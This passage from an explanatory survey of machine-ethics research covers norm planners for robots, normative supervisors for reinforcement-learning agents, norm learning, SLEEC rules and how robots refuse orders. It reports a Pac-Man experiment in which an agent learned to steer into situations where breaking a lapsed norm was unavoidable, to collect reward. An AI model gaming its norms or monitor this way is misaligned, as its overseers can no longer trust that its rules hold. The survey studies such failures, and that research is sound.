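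People also have to supply the formulas and the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz don't say how they chose 200 or 40,000, and they didn't ask anyone whether the resulting decisions were right. The planner needs the exact probability of every outcome, which they admit is rarely available in practice. They tested the planner only in simulation.

### Whether a weighted duty is still a duty

The planner adds up penalties and picks the lowest total, which looks more like consequentialism than deontology. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, describe a consensus among researchers that software agents in open environments may break a norm if they are better off accepting the penalty. This treats a norm rather like a parking charge, which a driver can pay without having done anything wrong. But someone who breaks a promise, even for a good reason, may still owe an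 apology.

The weights also allow trades that few people would accept. Suppose the robot must either hit a wall and damage itself or take a one-off 0.4% risk of knocking someone over and injuring them. The penalty for the risk is 40,000 × 0.004 = 160, and the penalty for the damage is 200, so the robot takes the risk. It would even accept a 0.2% risk of injuring someone, with a penalty of 80, to avoid leaving one mess on the floor forever, with a penalty of 100. The robot's household chore and the safety of the people it works for are measured on the same scale, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other.

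A defender of weights could answer that Ross's duties can be outweighed too, and nobody concludes that they aren't duties. This reply is partly right, because the planner adds up violations of particular norms, not happiness or other good results, and it records which norms the robot has suspended. But Ross did not claim that all duties fit on a single numerical scale, and the Andersons reported a proof that no simple set of weights could capture the ethicists' verdicts on patients who refuse treatment.

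Minimising a total also conflicts with a view many deontologists would hold, that a robot must not injure anyone, even to reduce the number of injuries it causes overall. If injuring one person now were the only way to avoid injuring two others a few steps later, the planner would have the robot injure the one.

### Strict ranking and a robot that explains itself

A strict ranking prevents some of these trades. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives each rule a weight and a priority. The planner uses weights to trade off rules of equal priority, but it never breaks a higher-priority rule to avoid breaking lower-priority ones, however many there are. A rule can also count violations separately for each object, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one.

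One example is a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one, but it could take the other without paying. The rule against leaving with unpaid goods has priority 1, and the rule about bringing everything the person wants has priority 0, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch. The rules' weights make no difference here because their priorities differ.

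Strict ranking has its own problems. If the person needed insulin and the robot could not afford it, the same two rules would make the robot come home without any. A designer could add a higher rule about saving lives, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

Uncertainty is a more general problem for strict rankings, because the slightest difference in the risk of breaking the top norm settles the choice, however much is at stake lower down. A vacuum robot that ranked avoiding injury first would probably never leave its dock, since moving around a home always carries some risk of tripping someone. Kasenberg and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that every action has a known and certain result. One possible compromise is a threshold below which the robot treats all risks of breaking the higher norm as equal, but someone has to choose the threshold, much as someone has to choose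 the weights.

The shopping robot can also justify its decisions, using the same rules that determined them. When someone asks why it did something, it constructs an alternative course of action and compares the rules this would break with those broken by its actual choice. If asked why it did not leave with everything, it answers that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules. If the person asks for details, it explains that it would have bought the watch and left without paying for the glasses. If asked why it bought the glasses, it says that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule.

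Kasenberg and colleagues showed transcripts of such conversations to 89 people online. The robot's explanations were either full, vague (for example, that the alternative would have broken more important rules), or stiff word-for-word translations of the formulas. Participants found the full explanations clearer than the other two kinds and felt they better understood how the robot made decisions. They also trusted the robot more when it gave full explanations than when it recited formulas. The paper describes its hypotheses as confirmed, but the gain in trust over the vague explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). The study measured how well participants thought they understood the robot, but did not test whether they could predict its behavior.

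A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), describes a robot whose norms users can change in ordinary language. A user can add a norm with a sentence beginning "you must", remove one, or ask the robot to suppose that its norms were different. This makes it easier to supply norms by hand, but the user still has to decide how important each one is.

### Supervising a machine that learns

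All of these planners need a model of how the world responds to the robot's actions. A reinforcement learning agent does not need one, because it learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues add norms to an agent that has finished learning. Their supervisor resembles Arkin's governor. At each step it uses defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions and priorities, to remove every action that would violate a norm. The agent then picks the best of the remaining actions.

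Arkin's governor can always fall back on not attacking. The supervisor has no such fallback, because sometimes every available action breaks a norm, including standing still. When that happens, it scores each action by the number of rules the action complies with minus the number it violates, and allows only the actions with the highest score. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wrote about conflicts between commands in the Vedas. His school held that the norm that conflicts with the fewest others should take precedence.

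Counting violations spares the designer from choosing weights, but it treats them all as equally serious. If the vacuum robot had to either injure someone or damage itself and interrupt a phone call, a simple count would favour the injury because it breaks only one norm. The designer can prevent this by giving some norms priority over others. The count also depends on how people write the rulebook, because splitting one ban into two overlapping rules makes a violation count twice.

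The researchers tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A power pellet briefly makes the ghosts edible, and eating one earns 200 points. In the "vegan" version, a norm forbids eating ghosts. Over 1,000 games, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate an average of 1.74 per game without the supervisor and 0.043 with it. The agent won about 91% of its games either way. Nearly all the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was between two edible ghosts and every move risked eating one.

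In two further experiments, norms that sounded reasonable worked badly. The researchers first tried to prevent these dilemmas by forbidding Pac-Man to eat power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become edible. Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games, partly because the agent kept recommending moves that the supervisor rejected, and Pac-Man sometimes stood still until a ghost caught it. When the researchers banned whole areas around the power pellets, Pac-Man could not reach all its food and lost every game.

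In the other experiment, the ban on eating ghosts lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had broken it. Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, more than twice as many as under the permanent ban. The number of games in which it broke the ban also rose, to 55. Neufeld and colleagues' explanation is that the agent learned to enter situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable, because it was rewarded for the ghosts it ate after the ban had lapsed.

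The supervisor handled a contrary-to-duty obligation better. The researchers added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. The supervisor then recommended only standing still in a position where every option broke the ban on eating ghosts.

### Teaching the agent about norms in advance

Because the supervisor checks one action at a time, it can't steer the agent away from trouble that lies several moves ahead. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose route crosses private land. If the supervisor objects only when the car reaches the boundary, the car has to turn back, although it could have taken another road from the start. Neufeld therefore also uses the supervisor during training, to penalise each action that violates a norm. These are the results for a small version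 of Pac-Man with a single ghost:

| Training | Supervisor active during play? | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Game score only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Score and penalties | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Score and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Penalties during training greatly reduced the violations but did not eliminate them. The supervisor alone prevented them but made the agent play worse. Combining the two worked best, because the agent had learned to play well within the rules and the supervisor blocked its remaining violations.

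Neufeld trained the agent in two ways, once by adding weighted penalties to the game score and once by ranking compliance strictly above the score. Both methods produced the same behaviour. Neufeld also cites a result by Rodriguez-Soto and co-workers which implies that, if full compliance is achievable, some weight is large enough to make the two methods agree. A designer who knows the environment can therefore imitate a strict ranking with a large enough weight, but that weight may be too small in another environment. With its figure of 40,000, the vacuum robot puts people first when the risk of injury is 12.5%, but not when a one-off risk is 0.4%.

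The two approaches also differ in how they treat a norm that the robot was right to break. If one norm overrides another in Neufeld's system, the agent receives no penalty for breaking the weaker one. This seems correct for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but wrong for an agent that created the conflict itself, say by making two incompatible promises, because the agent has no incentive to avoid doing so again. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner applies a penalty for every suspended norm, even if suspending it was the best option, so their robot has a reason to avoid conflicts it can foresee. However, the planner would also penalize a robot that was not at fault.

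Neufeld's 2022 training method could not teach contrary-to-duty obligations properly, because an agent that broke the first duty received the same penalty whether or not it then did the next best thing. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) use a different training technique that minimises penalties for violations. They report that it captured these obligations in case studies, along with exceptions and duties with a time element. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) replaces LTL with a logic for reasoning about probabilities, but does not yet deal with conflicting norms.

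## Working out which norms apply in a given context

Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot applies all its norms wherever it goes, which works in a two-room home. But a hospital robot moves between places where the same act can be required or forbidden. It should answer a visitor who asks for directions at the front desk, and stay quiet beside a patient who has just fallen asleep. If its norms were simply "answer questions" and "keep quiet", they would often conflict in situations where a person would see no conflict.

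Which norms apply can depend on who may be present and what happens, as well as on the place. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a home robot entering a bathroom, where a privacy norm applies because somebody may be inside. Ribino and Lodato describe a robot that goes to a post office to collect a parcel. It sits on a free chair, which is acceptable until an elderly customer arrives. The robot then changes its plan and gives up the seat.

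### Asking people what the norms are

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, build context into the definition of a norm, which has five parts:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C is the context and A is the action. D_f combines the type of norm with its force, meaning how strongly people demand the action from each other. It can range from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest obligation. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community complies. Force separates a norm from a habit. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of others in the way people demand that others queue for coffee.

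In one study of which norms a context brings to mind, researchers showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. Each person saw four of the eight scenes and had a minute per scene to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers then took the ten most common answers of each type for each scene. Of the 80 obligations, 70 (87.5%) appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 (46%) of the 80 prohibitions.

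These figures probably exaggerate how much norms change from place to place, because people list what is distinctive about a scene. Few people would list a ban on stabbing for a library, for example, even though it applies there. A second study, with 100 people, supports this reading. For each scene, participants judged seven norms from that scene's own list and seven from the lists for other scenes. Nearly everyone accepted the scene's own obligations, but they also accepted about half of those from other scenes. They accepted the scene's own prohibitions only slightly more often than those from other scenes. A designer could therefore reasonably store many prohibitions once, for all contexts, and have the robot load its obligations by context.

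Malle and colleagues would use such answers, along with training manuals and interviews, to give a robot its starting set of norms. People would then improve the set through a game in which players correct the robot's proposals for carrying out a task. A player can tell the robot that it has mistaken the context, add a norm it lacks, or change a norm's force. When norms conflict, the robot picks the plan with the lowest violation cost, much as Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner does, and treats efficiency as one more norm with a modest force. The researchers had not yet tested the whole system when they published the design.

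Their nurse robot has a norm to be quiet in a patient's room, and narrower norms to answer a patient's question and to announce itself when it delivers medicine. These only appear to contradict each other, because the narrower norms apply in more specific contexts. But if the patient is asleep when the medicine arrives, the norm about announcing still applies, so the robot will wake the patient even if the medicine could wait. A player could fix this by adding another context, but only if the game happened to include a sleeping patient.

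The robot also has to recognise its context. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, consider two ways to do this. The robot could classify the whole scene and load the norms for it, or each feature of the scene, such as somebody giving a speech, could activate its own norms without the robot naming the scene. At a birthday party in a library, a robot that classified the scene would have to choose between "library" and "party", while one that responded to features would activate norms for both and have to settle the conflict by comparing their force. In 2019, the researchers thought that machines could not recognise who was doing what, and in which role. Models trained on images and text have since become much better at it.

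### Uncertainty intervals

A robot that learns norms from people should also keep track of how much evidence it has for each one. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, write a norm like this:

D_C [α, β] A

D is an obligation, prohibition or permission, C is the context, and A is an action or a state. The number α measures how far the evidence supports the norm, and β is 1 minus the support for its opposite. The gap between α and β measures how much the evidence leaves undecided. An interval of [1, 1] means the norm certainly applies, [0, 0] means it certainly does not, and [0, 1] means the robot has no evidence either way. In one of the paper's examples, the obligation to be quiet in a library has the interval [0.9, 1]. The method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which, unlike a single probability, can distinguish a lack of evidence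 from evenly balanced evidence.

When a person answers a question about the norm, the robot takes a weighted average of the old interval and the answer:

new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × (α from the answer)

The same formula applies to β, and the weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. As a simplified illustration, let p₂ be 0.2, and let a yes count as [1, 1] and a no as [0, 0]. A robot that asks three people whether it may talk in a library might then update its interval like this:

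| Answer | Interval |
|---|---|
| None yet | [0, 1] |
| Yes | [0.20, 1] |
| Yes | [0.36, 1] |
| No | [0.29, 0.80] |

Each answer narrows the interval by a fifth, whether or not it agrees with the earlier ones. A narrow interval around 0.5 therefore means that the robot has heard many answers and that people disagree.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the method in a simulation, using people's judgments of whether various actions were permitted in each scene. Two software agents moved from a library into a boardroom and learned from what they observed on the way. One always had definite information about which room it was in. The other had uncertain information near the doorway and counted what it observed there towards both rooms.

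| Permission | People who agreed | Agent sure of its location | Agent unsure near the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |

The first agent's four intervals all contain the proportion of people who agreed, while none of the second agent's do. The second agent's intervals are also narrower, as Sarathy and colleagues had predicted, because it used some observations twice. This is worrying in a robot that acts on its norms, because the agent with worse perception would also be more confident.

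The intervals also don't indicate when a context is too broad. Some of the 42% who would allow talking in a library may have been thinking of the checkout desk, and some of the others of the reading room. An interval around 0.42 summarises their answers well but is a poor guide in either place. If a librarian asked the robot to read aloud at a children's story hour, it would still use the figure for libraries in general.

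### A robot that asks what it may do

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used the same kind of interval on Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot. They drove it to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on the Penn State campus. In each room, Pepper filmed its surroundings for 20 seconds and either guessed the type of room or reported that it was new. An experimenter then typed in the correct answer. Pepper was right eight times out of ten.

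Pepper then asked up to three randomly chosen yes/no questions about whether it was permitted to talk loudly, talk quietly, be quiet, listen, watch or walk there. The first answer about an action set the interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0], so a single reply left no uncertainty. In the first library, Pepper was told that it was not permitted to talk quietly. In the second, it was told that it was permitted to, and the interval widened from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5].

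Other actions ended at [0.5, 1], presumably because the yes came before the no. If so, the order of one yes and one no can determine which answer the robot favors.

Another problem is that the classroom intervals count against everything Pepper could do with its voice, including staying quiet. Talking loudly has the interval [0, 0], while talking quietly and being quiet both have [0, 0.5]. People would not normally hold all three views at once, but a robot that asks about one action at a time, in two different classrooms, can easily collect inconsistent answers. A planner that used these norms would face a conflict that is in the robot's records but not in people's actual views.

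Pepper never had to resolve that conflict, because Ayub and Wagner left acting on the norms for future work. The answers came from an experimenter, who typed them based on earlier studies of norms, rather than from the librarians, students and staff who used the rooms. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can recognise rooms and store answers about them, but not that it can learn a community's norms by questioning its members.

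Pepper learned that it was permitted to talk loudly in kitchens, with an uncertainty interval of [1, 1], which represents complete certainty. The interval would be the same in a shared house at two in the morning, because the room would still look like a kitchen. The interval measures uncertainty about the answers Pepper received, but not about circumstances that nobody mentioned.

### Comparing a plan with known cases

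Norms are useful to a robot only if they affect what it does. DIARC, a robot architecture used at Tufts University, combines vision, navigation, planning and conversation. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposes adding norms to DIARC, both to choose how to handle objects and to check each action before the robot carries it out.

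In their example, someone in a kitchen asks the robot for something to cut a tomato. The planner divides the task into finding an object, picking it up and bringing it. Under one rule, which has the interval [0.8, 1], a person in a kitchen can cut with an object that has a sharp edge. The vision system gives a confidence of 0.95 that a knife has a sharp edge, and the robot's confidence that it is in a kitchen is 1. Multiplying these by the rule's lower bound (0.95 × 1 × 0.8) gives 0.76, so the conclusion that the knife is suitable has the interval [0.76, 1]. Under similar rules, the robot should hold the knife by the blade and offer the handle, unless the blade is dirty.

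Before each action, the program compares the current scenario with stored ones and checks whether the most similar one was morally acceptable. Here the robot is about to approach the person from behind, holding a knife. The example uses three stored scenarios:

| Stored scenario | Acceptable? | Similarity to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Someone surprises a person from behind and hits them with a baseball bat | No | 0.4465 |
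| Someone surprises a person from behind with flowers | Yes | 0.4285 |
| Someone carrying a hot saucepan warns people while passing behind them | Yes | 0.2910 |

The baseball bat is the closest match, so the program changes the plan so that the robot speaks before it approaches. The saucepan then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead. Unlike Arkin's governor, this check repairs the plan. The designer also does not need to write a separate rule about approaching people with knives.

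But the bat's margin over the flowers was only 0.018, and with a slightly different description of the scene, the robot would have walked up behind the person in silence. The check also fails if the person is wearing headphones, because a plan that includes a warning still resembles the saucepan scenario even though the person doesn't hear it. To catch this, the program would have to represent the purpose of a warning, which is to let the other person know what is coming. The paper is a proposal with a worked example, and Sarathy and colleagues did not test the system with people.

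### Vague norms

The norm "keep a polite distance" does not specify a distance in metres. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, so an engineer does not have to pick a single distance at which politeness begins. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) uses fuzzy logic in control software for social robots. In one of its examples, a distance of two metres is "low" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2. Fuzzy rules use these degrees to rate how sociable or hostile a situation is, and further rules set details of the robot's behaviour, such as how loudly it speaks.

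SONAR also contains ordinary obligations and prohibitions. For example, in a social situation, the robot must greet a person at a social distance if it has not greeted them yet. It must not introduce a topic of conversation before the greeting.

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested the SONAR software on a Nao robot in casual conversations with people. Participants found these conversations more positive and enjoyable than ones with a robot that had no explicit awareness of norms, and they trusted the SONAR robot more. However, the comparison robot also lacked proactive behaviour such as starting a conversation, so the norms may not explain the whole difference.

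The software can also learn what "medium" means in a particular society. It collects the distances people keep in social situations, then moves the centre of "medium" towards their average and adjusts the width of the range that fully counts as medium to match their standard deviation. If people stand 1.2 metres apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, distances from 1.1 to 1.3 metres should ideally count fully as medium. The researchers tested this part only in computer simulations.

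If a hospital robot spent its first week in crowded lifts and its software classed those rides as social, the software would wrongly infer that people like to stand about 40 centimetres apart. The robot might then stand that close to patients on the ward. People in a lift stand close together because they have no choice. In Malle and colleagues' terms, the software measures how prevalent a behaviour is, but not whether anyone demands it.

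### Rules with layered exceptions

Another approach is to write the exceptions into the rule. Beverley Townsend and co-workers introduced SLEEC rules in 2022; the letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Philosophers, lawyers and people who know the workplace start with general principles such as privacy and autonomy, list what the robot can do, and draft a rule. They then look for conflicts and refine the rule until none remain. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the general pattern:

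when C₀ then O₀ unless C₁ in which case O₁ unless C₂ in which case O₂

Each C is a condition and each O is the response it requires. In the standard example, a user asks a nursing home robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. But if the undressed user is highly distressed, it should open them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated this rule into ordinary logic. Let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed, and h that the user is highly distressed. The possible obligations are to open the curtains (o), not to open them (n), and to give the explanation (s):

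(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The word "unless" was the difficult part. Troquard and colleagues argue that "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not itself mean "if the user is undressed, do not open them", although listeners infer this. Somebody can say that Ana will attend a meeting unless she is in Rome, then add without contradiction that she may join remotely if she is. In the same way, the clause about distress can reverse the clause about clothing. A SLEEC rule therefore needs "in which case" after each "unless" to specify what the robot should do when the exception applies.

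Software can check a set of these rules before anyone uses the robot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes rules for ALMI, an assistive robot. One rule requires the robot to tell the user about a meal within ten minutes of mealtime, or to remind them later if they are busy. A model checker finds pairs of rules that the robot cannot always obey together, and pairs in which one rule makes the other unnecessary.

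"Undressed" and "highly distressed" are vague too. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) turns both into scores. The user rates how much each type of garment counts towards being dressed. In the paper's example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, and a hat or socks 0.1, and the user counts as dressed at 0.8, so a top and trousers are enough but trousers and socks are not. The program estimates distress from the user's age, heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, and treats any score above 0.6 as high distress.

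A resident with a fever could have a fast pulse, high blood pressure and a high temperature while being calm. If she asked for the curtains to be opened, forgetting that she was undressed, the program would classify her as highly distressed and open them. The scores define "highly distressed" precisely, but they measure illness or exertion as much as distress.

The original rule has a gap that scoring cannot fix. Suppose two residents share a room, and one of them, fully dressed, asks the robot to open the curtains while the other is changing. The rule mentions only the user's clothes, so the robot must open them. A model checker would not flag a problem, because the rule creates no contradiction. The experts could add another "unless" clause for roommates, and later one for visitors, but they could only cover cases that somebody had thought of.

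### The spirit of a norm

A nurse would not open the curtains on the roommate, because she knows what the rule is for. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that robots need this kind of understanding. They define the "spirit" of a norm as the purposes and limits, usually unstated, that guide people in following it when circumstances change. In one of their cases, a delivery robot in Pittsburgh stopped on the ramp between the pavement and a pedestrian crossing, and a wheelchair user who was crossing could not get past it. The rules normally require waiting at a crossing until the light changes, but not when the robot is blocking somebody's only way off the road.

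Arnold and Scheutz doubt that designers can capture a norm's spirit by adding more conditions. When paramedics enter a library, the expectation of silence no longer applies to them. If they carry the patient out through an office and a bookshop, people there should stop what they are doing and make way. But an electrician making a critical repair to the building's wiring should carry on. A list of norms for libraries, offices and bookshops would not produce these results, because the reason behind all of them is the need to protect people from urgent danger.

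They also doubt that a robot could learn the spirit of a norm just by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers from people's behaviour what rewards would explain it. But it cannot distinguish what people do because they must from what they do because it suits them. If it never observes anyone pushing a stranger in the street, that could be because pushing is forbidden or because it is usually pointless. A robot trained this way would have no basis for pushing a distracted pedestrian out of the path of a lorry. Having people rate the robot's choices would help only gradually, and nobody knows how many ratings it would take to teach a norm such as "show her some respect". *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent without explicit norms cannot represent a conflict between them, and so cannot give a genuine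 explanation of how it resolved one.

Arnold and Scheutz propose that a robot should learn in four steps, which may overlap:

1. Learn which situations belong to the same context.
2. Learn explicit norms for that context.
3. Learn which of those norms to follow when they cannot all be satisfied.
4. Learn which permitted actions best achieve the robot's goal.

They consider only the fourth problem solved. The first is hard because situations in the same context may look nothing alike. People ask for directions in car parks, in hotel lobbies and over the phone, and these situations share only that one person wants to know the way and another may be able to tell them. The duty to answer also lapses if the person asking is a robber on the run or a stranger who wants to find somebody's home.

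For the curtain rule, a program would need a record of the rule's purpose, which is presumably to prevent people from being seen undressed against their will. Large language models can often supply the purpose of a familiar norm. The program would also need to work out who could see whom if the curtains were open, and to notice when following the rule's wording would defeat its purpose. A robot would need the same ability in the cases of the sleeping patient, the person with headphones and the crowded lift. In each case the robot has a norm that fits its description of the situation, but no record of the norm's purpose.

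If a robot with that record may depart from a rule whenever the rule's purpose seems to require it, engineers can no longer verify its behaviour by checking the rule alone. People could also persuade the robot to break its norms. Arnold and Scheutz point to research on how offenders excuse themselves, for instance by claiming that nobody will be hurt, and a robot that reasons about purposes would have to judge such claims. They want robots to have limited competence with norms and to make those limits clear.

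A cautious designer might let purposes add restrictions but never remove them. The robot could then keep the curtains closed for the roommate's sake, but it could not open them while the user was undressed just because the window faced a blank wall. This would work well in the nursing home, but it would not have helped in Pittsburgh, because staying where it was was already the most restrictive thing the robot could do.

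## Refusing orders and speaking up for a norm

People sometimes order a robot to do something wrong, whether by mistake, out of curiosity or to harm somebody. A robot that keeps track of norms can recognise such an order, but it also has to answer the person who gave it. Its answer can change what people nearby consider acceptable.

### How a robot decides to refuse

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. For example, a hospital robot told to fetch a patient's tablets should accept the order only if it meets all five.

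| Condition | What the robot has to establish | A possible reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | It knows how to do the task | Nobody has taught it to open the medicine cabinet |
| Capacity | It is physically able to do the task | Its gripper is broken |
| Priority and timing | It can do the task now | It is taking blood to an operating theatre |
| Social role | Its role obliges it to obey this person | A visitor gave the order |
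| Permissibility | The task breaks no norm | The patient has refused the tablets |

Few people would object to a robot refusing on any of the first three grounds. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) defend the other two with examples of robots that obey too readily. One follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked it to. Another leaves the common area of a care home, where it is supposed to stay available, to help one resident. A third, asked by a builder for one more plank, rips a board off the neighbour's fence.

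Briggs and Scheutz wrote software for the DIARC architecture that combines social role and permissibility in one rule:

obl(a, g) ∧ ¬per(a, ¬g) ⇒ goal(a, g)

The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. These two conditions are equivalent in standard deontic logic, but this software derives them from different information. The obligation comes from the speaker's role: the robot must do most things a supervisor wants, but only an administrator can give certain orders. The permission comes from a safety principle, under which any agent may leave a goal undone if achieving it might harm somebody, including the robot. An order therefore creates something like one of Ross's prima facie duties, which a risk of harm can cancel.

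Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the software on a Nao standing on a desk. The operator told it to sit down and then to stand up, and it did both. The operator then told it to walk forward, towards the edge. The software handled this order in four steps:

1. It interpreted the sentence as an order, meaning that the operator wanted the robot to move forward one metre.
2. It checked whether the robot knew how to do this, and found a stored script for walking.
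3. It applied the rule above. The operator had authority over the robot, and the robot had no information about any danger, so it adopted the goal.
4. It started the script, which uses sonar sensors to look for hazards. The sensors detected nothing to walk on ahead, so the goal failed.

The robot apologised and explained that there was no support ahead. It refused this first time only because the script had failed, as it might have with a broken motor. But the software had stored the missing support as a belief, so when the operator repeated the order, the result of step 3 changed to show that walking forward might harm the robot, which gave it permission not to do so. "But, it is unsafe," it replied. The operator promised to catch it. The software treated this promise as an exception to the prediction of harm, and when the operator gave the order a third time, the robot walked forward.

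The robot accepted the promise without checking whether the operator was trustworthy. A later version of DIARC can take trust into account. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes a robot without rear sensors that refuses to walk backward. When a person says the area behind it is safe, the robot answers that it cannot know this because it does not trust them.

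The 2015 rules also give the operator no way to argue that a risk to the robot is worth taking, even to save lives. The robot may decline any order that might damage it, and the operator can only dispute whether the damage will happen. Briggs and colleagues later rewrote Asimov's "Runaround" to show how such a conversation should go. In their version, Speedy reports that corrosive vapours would damage it, an engineer explains that the crew may die without the selenium, and Speedy goes to fetch it.

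In another of Scheutz and colleagues' demonstrations, someone asks a robot for a mug that belongs to Ravenna. The robot has a rule that using someone's property without their permission is improper, and its script for handing things over requires proper use. It therefore refuses, saying that the mug is Ravenna's and that the robot needs her permission. In the 2015 software, programmers wrote the explanations by hand for each type of failure. The later robot builds its explanation from the facts that triggered the rule, so the rule it cites is the one that determined its choice.

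People seem to take such refusals seriously. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues summarise, participants told a Nao robot to knock over towers of drink cans. It obeyed until they chose the red tower, which they had seen it finish building, and then it protested. Nearly everyone who had other towers left sent it to one of those instead. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had used up its limited number of refusals. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot, which showed signs of distress if people kept insisting, so some participants may have stopped out of sympathy.

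### Which reason to give

The sequence in which a robot checks the conditions affects what it says. Briggs and Scheutz's software first checks whether the robot knows how to do the task. If it doesn't, the robot says so and checks nothing further. Someone who told this robot to poison a colleague might hear only that it did not know how, which suggests that it would be willing to learn.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied which reasons people want to hear when a robot refuses an order that is both wrong and difficult. They showed 97 participants videos of a Nao robot standing between two people, one of whom was asleep. The other person told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants had read that pushing would be somewhat challenging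 for the robot and throwing nearly impossible. Each participant saw three of the nine requests and chose among four refusals for each one.

| Refusal | Times chosen (out of 291) |
|---|---|
| Gives only the moral reason | 132 |
| Gives both reasons | 126 |
| Gives no reason | 20 |
| Gives only the robot's limited ability | 13 |

About 89% of the choices included the moral reason. The proportions hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the action. Some participants who wanted only the moral reason said the robot's ability to throw things should not determine whether it throws liquid at people. Some who wanted both reasons thought mentioning the robot's limits would discourage people from asking again.

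A robot should therefore check whether an order is permissible even when it already has another reason to refuse. The evidence is weaker on whether it should also mention its limits, because participants already knew those limits. Hanson and colleagues measured only preferences, so their study does not show which refusal would best prevent a second attempt.

### When a question weakens a norm

Many orders are ambiguous, and robots commonly ask what the speaker meant. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams noticed that asking can cause trouble when the order is also immoral. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot knows two Seans. If it asks which one, it implies that it is willing to punch at least one of them. It may refuse once it has the answer, but it will have refused to punch only the Sean the speaker meant.

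The problem arises because robots typically ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before working out what the speaker intends or whether it is permissible. Jackson and Williams found this flaw in DIARC, the only architecture they knew of that could both reason morally and ask clarifying questions.

They tested the effect of such questions on 58 people recruited online. Everyone first watched a video in which a Pepper robot confirms that a colleague's experiment has been running all night on one of two computers. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), and how permissible the robot would think it was.

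Half of them then saw a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left or the right one. The others saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Everyone answered the two questions again.

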